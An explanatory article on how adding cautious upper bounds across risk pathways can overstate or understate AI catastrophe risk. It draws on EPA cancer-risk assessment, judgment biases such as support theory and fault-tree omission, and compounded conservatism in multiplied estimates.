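# How adding up worst-case bounds distorts AI risk assessments

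## What worst-case bounds are and why people add them up

In an AI risk assessment, a developer, regulator or outside evaluator describes the harms an AI system could cause and judges how likely and severe they are. Assessors usually list separate routes from the system to a harm, put a cautious upper bound on the risk from each, and combine those bounds into one overall number or rating. Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals worked this way decades before anyone assessed a language model, and much of the careful argument about what such a sum means comes from their field.

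An assessor might list eight ways in which a new model could cause a catastrophe over the coming year. The assessor is confident that each has a chance below 0.1%, so they add the eight limits and report a total risk "below 0.8%". Readers could take this as a forecast that the risk is around 0.8%, as a guarantee, or as a formality when the real risk is close to zero. The right reading depends on what the assessor meant by "confident", whether all eight chances could be at their limits together, and whether the list is complete.

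AI developers now publish overall risk ratings for their models, and legislators have begun to ask for the assessments behind them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 leave the method of assessment largely undefined. The code of practice under the EU law calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. An assessor who has analysed eight pathways and has a legal duty to report must therefore devise a way to combine them into an overall rating.

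### The basic terms

Engineers still use the definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a table with one row for each thing that can go wrong. A *pathway* is one such row, describing a route from an AI system to a harm. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In the small case, every row ends in a catastrophe, so only the probabilities differ.

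Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% probability that one pathway's yearly chance is 0.01% and a 10% probability that it is 0.1%. The *mean*, or expected value, is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.019%. A *percentile* is the value below which a stated share of the possible values lies. The 95th percentile here is 0.1%, because the lower value accounts for only 90% of the possibilities. The weights come from *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1986 critique of how US agencies assessed cancer risks. In their example, as here, the mean is about a fifth of the cautious figure and almost twice the most likely one.

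An *upper bound* is a figure that the true value does not exceed, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. The *worst case* is the outcome if every uncertain input takes its most harmful credible value. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came close to the worst case when it calculated "maximum individual risk" for air pollutants, which Nichols and Zeckhauser describe as the risk to an imaginary person who never leaves the point of highest pollution from birth to death. A *worst-case bound* is an upper bound based on assumptions like these.

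### Three things called an upper bound

Some upper bounds are logical limits. If a model can contribute to an attack only when somebody attempts one, the chance of a catastrophe by that pathway cannot exceed the chance of an attempt. Logic also dictates that the chance of at least one of eight events happening cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the events are linked. This rule is called the *union bound*. If each 0.1% bound in the small case were certain, the total of "below 0.8%" would be certain too, at least for the eight pathways on the list.

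A statistical confidence limit is weaker, because it comes from a sample. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of the EPA's methods by a US scientific advisory body, gives an example with mice. Three of 30 animals develop tumours at a given dose, which suggests a risk of 0.1. With so few animals, chance has a large effect, and there is roughly a 5% probability that the true rate is six in 30 or higher, so the upper confidence limit is 0.2. A larger experiment would bring the limit closer to the observed rate, but the limit would still account only for chance in sampling and not for the possibility that mice are a poor guide to people.

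Because of that doubt, some upper bounds are experts' cautious guesses. In a companion example, 200 of 1,000 mice develop tumours, so the risk to mice is 0.2 with hardly any sampling error, but scientists are evenly split over whether the effect occurs in humans. The lowest figure for the human risk is again zero, the highest 0.2 and the average 0.1, but testing more mice would not change these figures. The upper figure now rests on a judgement about which theory might be true, and neither theory allows a risk equal to the average. The National Research Council compared relying on that average to the mistake of stationing relief workers in Alabama when a hurricane will strike either New Orleans or Tampa, because Alabama lies between them.

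The EPA described its cancer estimates as "plausible upper bounds", which Nichols and Zeckhauser explain meant that the true risk was almost certain to be no higher. Assessors reached these estimates through a long series of cautious choices, usually without calculating the percentile of the result. In one case where it was calculated, for a coal-fired power plant, the EPA's figure was only at the 83rd percentile, and the 95th was 2.5 times higher. A study of the chemical butadiene suggested a much more cautious estimate, with the EPA's figure near 0.1 and a "reasonable worst-case" risk of 0.0015, although the National Research Council cautioned that this comparison mixed incompatible models. Neither case supports a general rule about how cautious a "plausible upper bound" is.

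Most bounds on AI catastrophes are cautious guesses, because the events have not happened and there is little to sample. An assessor's list may still mix all three kinds of bound with some best estimates. The National Academies' *Aggregation*, a chapter of the same 1994 review, calls it illogical to label a result a "plausible upper bound" if some of its inputs are upper confidence limits and others are best estimates. The label is most misleading when the best estimates are used for the most uncertain inputs, because caution would have changed those the most.

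### Chance, and uncertainty about the chance

Saying that a pathway has a yearly chance below 0.1% of leading to catastrophe leaves two things unknown: whether the catastrophe will happen this year, and whether its chance is 0.1%, 0.01% or something else.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished these by using "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. They imagined drawing blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The chance of getting number 632 or lower is 0.632, and everyone who knows the contents will agree on that figure because only the draw is uncertain. If nobody has counted the coupons, the contents are uncertain too, and a person can reduce that uncertainty by looking into the basket. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls randomness in events "aleatory" and uncertainty about the model that describes them "epistemic".

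Confusing the two can lead to a worse decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser ask which of two chemicals a person should prefer. Chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's expected risk is therefore 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A. Many people would still choose A to avoid the larger number, and an agency that compared upper bounds would make the same mistake. Disliking gambles is no reason to prefer A, because the person either gets cancer or does not.

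In the same example, a percentile can understate the risk instead of overstating it. The 95th percentile of chemical B's risk is zero, because there is a 95% probability that the chemical poses no risk. The 96th percentile is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who reported the usual 95th percentile would record no risk from a substance whose mean risk is 1 in 20,000.

For one person facing one chemical, the mean risk is enough. With many people or many pathways, the uncertainty around that mean also matters. If 100,000 people are exposed to chemical A, about ten will get cancer each year. If they are exposed to chemical B, the most likely number is zero, but there is a 5% chance of about a hundred, because any error in the estimate of B's risk applies to everyone exposed. Similarly, an assessor who has underrated a model's abilities may have set several of the eight limits too low.

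### Why assessors prefer bounds

The most obvious reason for using worst-case bounds is that data are scarce. The cancer risks that concerned the EPA were mostly 1 in 10,000 or less over a lifetime, too small to show up clearly even in a large population, so assessors had to extrapolate from animals or workers exposed to far higher doses. Builders of AI risk models have even less to go on, since they cannot check a forecast of catastrophe against past catastrophes. With so little data, an assessor may be able to argue that a risk is no higher than some figure but have no good argument for any particular lower figure. A bound is also easier to defend in public, because critics have to show that the true value could lie above it, whereas they can attack a best estimate as too high or too low.

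Underestimating a risk can also be worse than overestimating it. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Academies' 1994 review, makes this argument most fully. One committee member wrote the appendix for a group of members, and the full committee did not endorse it. It gives the example of a traveller taking a taxi to the airport who may find either no queue or a 20-minute queue at the ticket counter. The traveller does not plan for the average wait, because being ten minutes late is much worse than being ten minutes early. The appendix adds that scientific surprises, such as an unsuspected route of exposure, seem more likely to raise an estimate of harm than to lower it, though they can do either.

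Bounds are most clearly useful in screening. If even a deliberately high figure falls below the *risk threshold*, the level at which a developer or regulator requires action, nobody needs to refine it. A best estimate below the threshold is not enough to rule out action, since the true risk may easily be higher.

Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that society may want to be cautious, but thought that caution belongs in the decision, not the estimate. A homeowner may sensibly pay $200 to insure against an expected loss of $100 without believing that the house will burn down. When assessors build caution into the estimate, they apply it unevenly. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators will target the less dangerous substance.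 Regulators may also learn that the estimates tend to be too high and start to discount them, including the accurate ones.

The National Academies appendix answers part of this objection well. A decision-maker cannot add a sensible margin of safety without knowing how bad things might be, and only the assessor has that information. Also, nobody can calculate the mean without exploring the upper end of the distribution. For the lopsided distributions common in this field, if an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is about 14 times the median. The assessor therefore has to work out the high figures anyway. That does not justify reporting the high figure alone, which does little harm in screening but is a poor basis for ranking pathways. The problem grows when somebody adds up eight figures that are each cautious to an unknown degree.

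### Improbable totals and misleading totals

People add bounds because a threshold for catastrophe applies to the model as a whole, so eight separate bounds are of little use to a regulator. Addition requires no information about how the pathways are connected, and if the bounds are logical limits, their sum is a valid limit on the total. The EPA added cancer risks across chemicals in this way. The National Academies chapter judged this appropriate for a single screening figure, but warned that adding upper confidence limits may not be appropriate when the assessor also wants to describe the uncertainty. If eight limits each hold with 95% confidence, their sum does not generally hold with 95% confidence.

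Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, distinguished two complaints about such sums. A sum is *improbable* if there is only a remote possibility that the true total is as high, and *misleading* if the true total is likely to be very different from it. Cogliano concluded from four case studies of cancer risks that a sum can be improbable and still close enough to the true total to be useful.

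If each of the assessor's eight pathways has a chance of 0.01% with probability 90% and 0.1% with probability 10%, the mean of their total is about 0.15%, whether or not the uncertainties are related. The probability that all eight chances are at their upper values, for a total of 0.8%, is one in 100 million if the uncertainties are unrelated, but 10% if a single unknown fact settles all eight, such as whether the model is much more capable than its tests indicated. Reporting 0.8% leads to the right decision if the threshold for action is 1%, but if the threshold is 0.5%, it triggers action over a risk whose mean is less than a third of that level.

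The total can also be too low. Eight pathways with the profile of chemical B would each have a 95th percentile of zero, so the sum of those percentiles would be zero, while the mean of the total would be 1 in 2,500. A missing pathway also adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current AI risk models may work as lower bounds because they include only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Critics of early nuclear risk studies had made the same complaint, and Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding a row called "other" to the table and asking what probability to give it.

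## Drawing up the list of pathways

Much of the total depends on how the assessor divides up the danger. In the small case, eight pathways with a limit of 0.1% each gave a total below 0.8%. Suppose a colleague divides the same dangers into twelve pathways and, having little evidence, is also unwilling to set a limit below 0.1% for any of them. The colleague reports a total below 1.2%. If the risk threshold is 1%, the model passes under the first assessment but not the second, although the two assessors agree about everything the model can do.

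An assessor could defend a list of five, 24 or several hundred pathways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Slattery and colleagues merged 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of the 1,725 risks in them into 24 groups. A list of any length can have three faults. Two headings may cover the same event (overlap), extra headings may raise the sum when the danger is no greater (splitting), and an unlisted pathway counts as zero (omission).

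### Overlap

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of the 24 groups of risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, meaning for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. Under the assumption that governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and those 18 estimates alone add up to more than 180%.

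That figure is the expected number of headings under which a catastrophe would occur, not the chance of a catastrophe, because one catastrophe can come under several headings. The heading "dangerous capabilities" (average 21.5%) covers AI systems able to help design weapons, and another covers people who use AI to make weapons or mount cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. A third heading, "competitive dynamics" (16.6%), covers developers who race one another and release unsafe systems, which is a cause of the disasters listed under other headings. If a rushed release led to a bioweapon attack, the attack would count under all three. This overlap doesn't undermine the study, whose purpose was to rank the risks.

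The chance of A or B is the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both. Suppose that two of the eight pathways are "thieves steal the model and cause a catastrophe" and "someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon". Each has a chance of exactly 0.1%, and a catastrophic biological attack with a stolen model, which counts under both, has a chance of 0.06%. The chance of at least one of the two is then 0.14%, and the chance of at least one of all eight is no more than 0.74%. The union bound of 0.8% still holds, because overlap can only make the sum too high. But the double counting is hard to notice, because 0.8% is a plausible total, unlike 180%.

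Trying to remove overlap between pathways can leave some risks uncounted. In building the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the single most relevant group. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, although Jackson and colleagues still find many overlapping entries in the repository. In an assessment, however, different teams often estimate the risks under different headings. The biology team may leave attacks with stolen models to the security team, while the security team assumes that anything involving a pathogen belongs to biology. It is safer to divide the attacks by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the attacker stole the model or had ordinary access to it, so that every attack falls on one side or the other.

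### Splitting

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 tasks that might provoke a dangerous failure, and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is just under 1%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit. In general, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, here 3/300.

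The developer now sorts the same tasks into ten categories of 30. Each category has a limit of about 3/30, or 10%. If each accounts for a tenth of the model's use, the weighted total is also 10%, because it is an average of ten equal figures. If the developer adds the ten limits instead, the total is 100%, even though the model has passed the same 300 tests.

| Categories | Tests in each | Limit for each | Weighted by share of use | Simply added |
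|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | about 1% | about 1% | about 1% |
| 3 | 100 | about 3% | about 3% | about 9% |
| 10 | 30 | about 10% | about 10% | about 100% |
| 30 | 10 | about 26% | about 26% | about 780% |
| 300 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 28,500% |

The weighted total rises because it assumes that the developer was unlucky in every category at once. A model that fails 10% of the tasks in a category still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 of them in a row. If it failed 10% of the tasks in each of the ten categories, its chance of passing all 300 would be about two in 100 trillion. The simple sum makes the same assumption and also measures the wrong quantity. It is an upper limit on the expected number of failures across ten tasks, one from each category, rather than on the chance that the model fails a given task.

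Pooling the tests is not always right either. The 1% limit applies only when tasks arrive in the same mix as the tests. An attacker who found a weak category would use it every time, and 30 clean tests in a category do not support a limit below about 10%. To be 95% confident about all ten categories together, the developer would have to raise each limit to about 16%. A developer worried about attackers has good reason to split the tests, but should then report the limit for the worst category, which is still far below the sum of the ten limits.

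### When the figures come from judgement

For most catastrophic pathways, the figures are estimates from experts, who have no series of test results to count. Psychologists have found that splitting a pathway into several raises these estimates too.

The best-known account is Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, people put the probability that an American's death was due to heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. Others, asked about natural causes as a whole, said 58%. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description has "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the combined support for A and B.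 A broad description such as "natural causes" usually has less support than the combined support for its parts when each is named.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford. Each was told that a student had taken a particular course and had to be majoring in one of economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and then judged the probability of each major. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but only seven people gave totals that low. To see how the theory explains this, suppose all four majors have equal support, but someone considering economics gives the vague alternative, "not economics", only half the support that its three parts deserve. They will judge the probability of economics to be 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. They will also give 40% to each of the other majors,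 for a total of 160%.

Experience doesn't reliably prevent this, since Koehler and colleagues cite the same pattern in physicians and options traders. They also found that totals were higher when the course fitted all four majors, as statistics did, than when it fitted none of them well, as with French literature. An AI assessor may face a similar situation when a new model does better at coding, planning and chemistry, which is evidence for many pathways at once. The real chances of all these pathways may have risen, whereas four competing majors can't all become more likely. But the assessor has no fixed total of 100% to check the answers against, so any inflation is much harder to detect.

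The sum of people's estimates for the parts can exceed their estimate for the whole and still be more accurate. About nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the people who considered those causes separately came closer to the truth. Koehler and colleagues suggest that naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked. This can improve estimates for common events, but a rival explanation gives more reason to distrust the sum for very rare ones.

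Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, attribute the effect to random noise. People estimate a probability by recalling cases and occasionally misread one. If they misread one case in 100, an event with a true chance *p* gets an average estimate of 0.98*p* + 1%. Eight mutually exclusive pathways with chances of 0.1% each would then get about 1.1% each, or 8.8% in all. Someone who judged the same eight as a single event would estimate about 1.8%, and the true total is 0.8%. Splitting the same risk into one more pathway adds about one percentage point to the total. Experts cannot recall past AI catastrophes, so the recall mechanism applies only loosely, but any tendency to overestimate tiny probabilities would inflate the total in the same way.

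Splitting a list usually raises the judged total, but there are exceptions. Wisniewski and colleagues found that spelling out some of the possibilities within a description did not generally raise its judged probability, and lowered it when the examples were untypical. Their finding concerns the wording of a single question, so it is weaker evidence against the excess that appears when people judge the parts separately and somebody adds the answers. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which judgements added up to too little as well as too much. Because the effect varies, nobody can correct for it by subtracting a standard percentage.

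This effect could easily arise in current methods for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) makes it a principle to break complicated scenarios into parts small enough to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) asks experts for a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter in turn. Its procedure, in which experts investigate, discuss and estimate before the organisers aggregate the answers, is designed to reduce overconfidence. Overconfidence is a different problem from an inflated sum, since an expert could give well-judged intervals for every part and still give central figures that are collectively too high. It would be cheap to test for the effect directly by having one group of experts estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe and another estimate it heading by heading.

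Murray and colleagues also experiment with language models in place of human experts, but models have shown the same weakness. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events. One check compared the probability of "A or B" with the probabilities of its two exclusive parts, "A" and "B but not A". The parts should add up to the whole, but in the models' answers, as in people's, they tended to add up to more. The larger models did better, and all four are now several generations old, so the error may now be much smaller, though it has probably not vanished. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that across 19 models, the percentages given for opposite probability words do not reliably add up to 100. However, that paper tests vocabulary, and it describes the mechanism as different from splitting an event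 into parts.

### Omission

Overlap and splitting usually push a total up. Omission pushes it down, and people are bad at noticing it.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 cars that would not start and say how many belonged to each branch. People who saw the full tree put about eight cars under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, where the first group had put a total of 39 cars. The second group should therefore have put about 47 cars under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there.

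Expertise helped only partly. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book written for the CIA, describes the version of the experiment with experienced mechanics. When the diagram left out the ignition system, they raised the "other" category by only about half as much as they should have, even though they knew that cars have ignition systems.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed the effect and tested three explanations for it. The main reason was that the missing causes did not come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to added to the problem, but trust that the tree's author had included everything important did not. A warning that the list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to do much to prevent omissions, because it does not supply the missing items.

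Experts may also think of the wrong pathways. Touzet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. Even a long list made this way can miss ordinary dangers.

A systematic search is more promising. Wisakanto and colleagues start by classifying what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors consider how each of these could produce harm, alone or in combination, and also work backwards from the harms to the features that would make them possible. This forces them to consider pathways that have not appeared in the news. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that most organisations do not systematically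 list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Assessors can also search databases of past events, though the number of entries is not a measure of risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into "incidents", in which harm has occurred, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, concerns a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic published in August 2026. The monitor classes the story as a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that no harm had occurred, but the entry's summary mentions recent cyber incidents inside the company.

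Adding incidents and hazards together produces a number with no clear meaning. If a database held 20 incidents and 80 hazards, and one hazard in ten eventually caused harm, the 100 entries would correspond to 28 harmful events. A hazard that later became an incident would count twice, and a developer that published more warnings would appear more dangerous than one that published fewer. The entries are more useful for finding pathways to investigate.

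No search can show that a list of pathways is complete. Engineers who assess a reactor can list most of the ways its known components might fail, but a general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of uses. Jackson and colleagues, reporting in September 2026 on a workshop with 22 experts, found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, where researchers have catalogued attackers' methods in detail, risk models cover only part of the field. There are no past cases of loss of control over an AI system to suggest what a list is missing.

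Jackson and colleagues think that risk models which give only a lower bound because they leave out some pathways can still identify the most important pathways and help to compare safeguards. They are much less suitable for showing that an AI model is below a risk threshold, which requires an upper bound. But an incomplete risk model gives a lower bound only if its figures for the listed scenarios are not too high. If those figures are inflated, the total could be too high or too low.

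The sum of the upper bounds is an upper bound on the total risk only if the list of pathways is complete. Otherwise, the assessor has to add a figure for everything else, as Kaplan and Garrick did with a row called "other". The fault-tree experiments suggest that most people would set this figure too low. Some builders of numerical models include a "leak" term to cover missing pathways. Anthropic instead claims that its list of pathways is sufficient.

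Caution in the figures for the listed pathways can sometimes make up for the missing ones. In the small case, the eight pathways had a mean total of about 0.15% and a reported limit of 0.8%, leaving a margin of 0.65%. If the missing pathways carry a risk of 0.3%, the true total is 0.45%, still below the reported limit. But nobody chose that margin to cover missing pathways, and better work on the listed ones will reduce it. Suppose further testing justifies cutting each limit from 0.1% to 0.03%, while the risk from the eight pathways stays at 0.15%. The assessor now reports a total below 0.24%, although the true total is still 0.45%.

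## Setting an upper bound on one pathway

An upper bound such as the 0.1% on each of the eight pathways is often the product of several estimates. For an attack that uses an AI model, an assessor might multiply the number of groups who want to carry one out, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. People who build numerical AI risk models also multiply estimates this way. If the assessor is cautious about every factor, the product is far more cautious than any one of them, so the risk is exaggerated before anyone adds the pathways together.

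Suppose the assessor's middle estimates are 20 groups, one attempt per group every two years, a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 deaths per success. Their product is 10 deaths a year. The assessor thinks each estimate could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, so to be safe they use the 95th percentile of each instead. The product rises to about 7,200 deaths a year, but there is only about a one in 2,000 chance that the true figure is that high. The 95th percentile of the product is about 270 deaths a year, and the mean is about 74.

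### Why caution compounds

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this effect "creeping safety". If an assessor multiplies several independent inputs, each set at a high percentile of its own distribution, the result falls at an even higher percentile of the risk distribution. Bogen illustrated this with lognormal inputs, for which the size of the jump is easy to calculate.

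A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Lognormal distributions suit estimates that could be wrong by some multiple. Let *n* be the number of factors and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm, which measures how uncertain the factor is. With σ = 1, a factor's 95th percentile is about 5.2 times its median. Let *p* be the percentile the assessor picks for every factor, written as a fraction, and *z*ₚ the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve at which that percentile lies. For the 95th percentile, *p* is 0.95 and *z*ₚ is 1.645.

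Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. Each cautious choice raises the sum by σ*z*ₚ, so *n* of them raise it by *n*σ*z*ₚ. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √*n*·σ, because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing one by the other puts the cautious product √*n*·*z*ₚ standard deviations above the middle. The percentile it reaches, *p*′, is therefore

*p*′ = Φ(√*n*·*z*ₚ)

where Φ (phi) is the share of a normal curve lying below a given number of standard deviations from its middle. For three factors at the 95th percentile, √3 × 1.645 is 2.85, and Φ(2.85) is 99.8%.

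The spread σ has dropped out, so three factors reach the 99.8th percentile whether the assessor knows them well or hardly at all. The spread does determine how far the result overshoots. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, used two measures of compounding: the percentile that the cautious product reaches, and the ratio *F* of that product to the true value at the percentile the assessor was aiming for. For equally spread lognormal factors,

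*F* = exp[(*n* − √*n*)·σ·*z*ₚ]

where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets.

| Factors at their 95th percentile | Percentile reached | *F* if σ = 0.5 | *F* if σ = 1 | Multiple of the mean if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 99th | 1.6 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 2.8 | 8 | 31 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 5.2 | 27 | 97 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 9.7 | 94 | 306 |

If each of the eight 0.1% limits came from three factors with σ = 1, each limit would already be eight times the 95th percentile for its own pathway.

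Multiplying medians instead of upper bounds makes the estimate too low. In the example, the product of the four medians is 10 deaths a year, but the mean is 74, because a factor at five times its median adds much more to the product than a factor at one-fifth of its median takes away. If the factors are independent, an assessor can find the mean of the product by multiplying their means. Finding the 95th percentile requires working out the distribution of the product, usually by simulation.

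### When the excess is large

Cullen worked through the simple lognormal case and five simulation analyses from earlier studies. Caution compounded dramatically in some cases and only slightly in others. The effect depends on the number of factors and their spread, but it can also depend heavily on whether one factor accounts for most of the uncertainty and whether the factors are related.

Suppose one of three factors has σ = 2 and the other two have σ = 0.2. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a value at only the 97.5th percentile of the product, and *F* is 1.9. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from one factor, so being cautious about the other two changes little. If the same overall uncertainty came equally from all three factors, the result would be at the 99.8th percentile and *F* would be about 11.

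Dependence between factors can also reduce the excess. If three factors with σ = 1 tend to be high together, with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, *F* falls from 8 to about 2.5. If a single unknown fact determines all three, their cautious values occur together and there is no compounding.

Sometimes one factor tends to be low when another is high, and then combining the worst case for each may describe a situation that cannot occur. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a successful attack this year, and ten skilled people each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.002. An assessor who takes the highest figure for the number of attackers and the highest figure for their skill will multiply about 1,000 people by one in 10,000 and get 0.1, which is 50 times too high because only ten of the attackers are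 skilled.

An overestimate is easiest to show when an agency has stated the percentile it wants. In Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, the EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of potentially exposed people should face a cancer risk above its goal. In *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued that the exposure assumptions prescribed by the EPA's own guidance, when combined, went beyond the "reasonable maximum exposure" the agency had defined. Clean-ups would therefore, they argued, have to be far stricter than the EPA had said it intended.

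Bogen's result implies that if the guidance set three independent, equally spread exposure factors at the 95th percentile of the population, only about 0.2% of people would have a higher exposure, instead of 5%. (The spread here reflects differences between people rather than ignorance, but the arithmetic is the same.) The EPA could legitimately have chosen that much protection, but the objection is that it openly chose one level and imposed a stricter one through its choice of inputs.

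### The dispute over hidden caution

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that this kind of hidden caution damaged regulation. They noted that doubling each of five independent factors makes the result 32 times too high. Their examples came from the EPA's cancer work. When the agency prioritized benzene from a group of chemical plants, it estimated emissions at about five times its final figure. It also modelled how the gas spread using data from Pittsburgh, where the weather tends to keep pollution near the ground. An industry critique found that this made the concentrations more than 50% too high on average. Together, the two choices exaggerated exposure more than sevenfold before anyone had considered how dangerous benzene was.

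Analysts estimating the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, considered only two options for each of three assumptions, and their estimates varied by a factor of 35,000. Nobody could say which combination of options was right, but standard procedure would have been to choose the most cautious option each time and report the highest estimate.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also argued that the caution that leads regulators to misrank substances exaggerates risks more when less is known about them. In the debate over air bags, people considered estimates far apart if they differed by a factor of two, whereas estimates for a carcinogen often differed by a factor of 100 or more. Always taking the high figure hardly changes the estimate for air bags but greatly inflates the one for the carcinogen, so regulators concentrate on the hazards they understand least. Using data from the most sensitive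 species has a similar effect, because a chemical is likely to look worse the more species scientists test.

Their best example was the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the lead in petrol. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with benzene. The benzene estimate extrapolated from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air. The lead estimate included only harms that researchers had documented at or near current levels, and for heart disease it counted only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing estimates made with such uneven caution could have misled the EPA into rejecting a rule whose benefits were at least three times its costs. The EPA adopted the rule, partly because even the inflated benzene figure, for emissions from service stations, was below four cancers a year.

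Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to critics of this kind in an article adapted from a 1989 law-journal paper. Finkel agreed that uneven caution distorts priorities, but doubted that the estimates were as cautious as people claimed. Assessors often left out indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower. They also assumed that everyone is equally susceptible, like the inbred rats in laboratory tests. Such errors make an estimate too low, at least for some people, and can offset cautious choices elsewhere.

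Some evidence supported Finkel. For about two dozen substances, scientists had reasonable data on both animals and humans, and one group found that cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with cancer rates in people. That is a small sample, and Finkel noted that the human figures might be too low because they came mostly from relatively healthy workers. In a more specific case, the EPA had cut its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of nine. A later uncertainty analysis suggested that the agency should have raised the original figure by 50% if it wanted a 95th-percentile estimate.

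Finkel also challenged the argument from compounding. The product of five cautious estimates is very unlikely to be too low, but that does not show that it is a bad guide to action. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre. Only about 20% of the homes exceeded that average, because a few homes with very high levels pulled it up. An estimate can likewise look exaggerated, because the true value is probably lower, and still be close to the mean.

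The National Academies appendix on "plausible conservatism" went further, showing that if the standard error of an estimate is a factor of 25 in either direction, its mean is nearly as high as its 95th percentile. Multiplying three such 95th percentiles gives a figure at the 99.8th percentile of the product, but only about 1.4 times the product's mean. An assessor who replaced that figure with the product's true 95th percentile would report a risk almost 600 times lower than the mean.

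This reply works well for quantities with no practical ceiling, and the number of deaths in a catastrophe may come close to that. It works less well for probabilities. If a success rate has a median of 1% and an uncertainty of that size, its 95th percentile would be about 200%, which is impossible. Most factors in an AI pathway other than damage have some natural limit, so their upper tails do less to justify the stacked figure.

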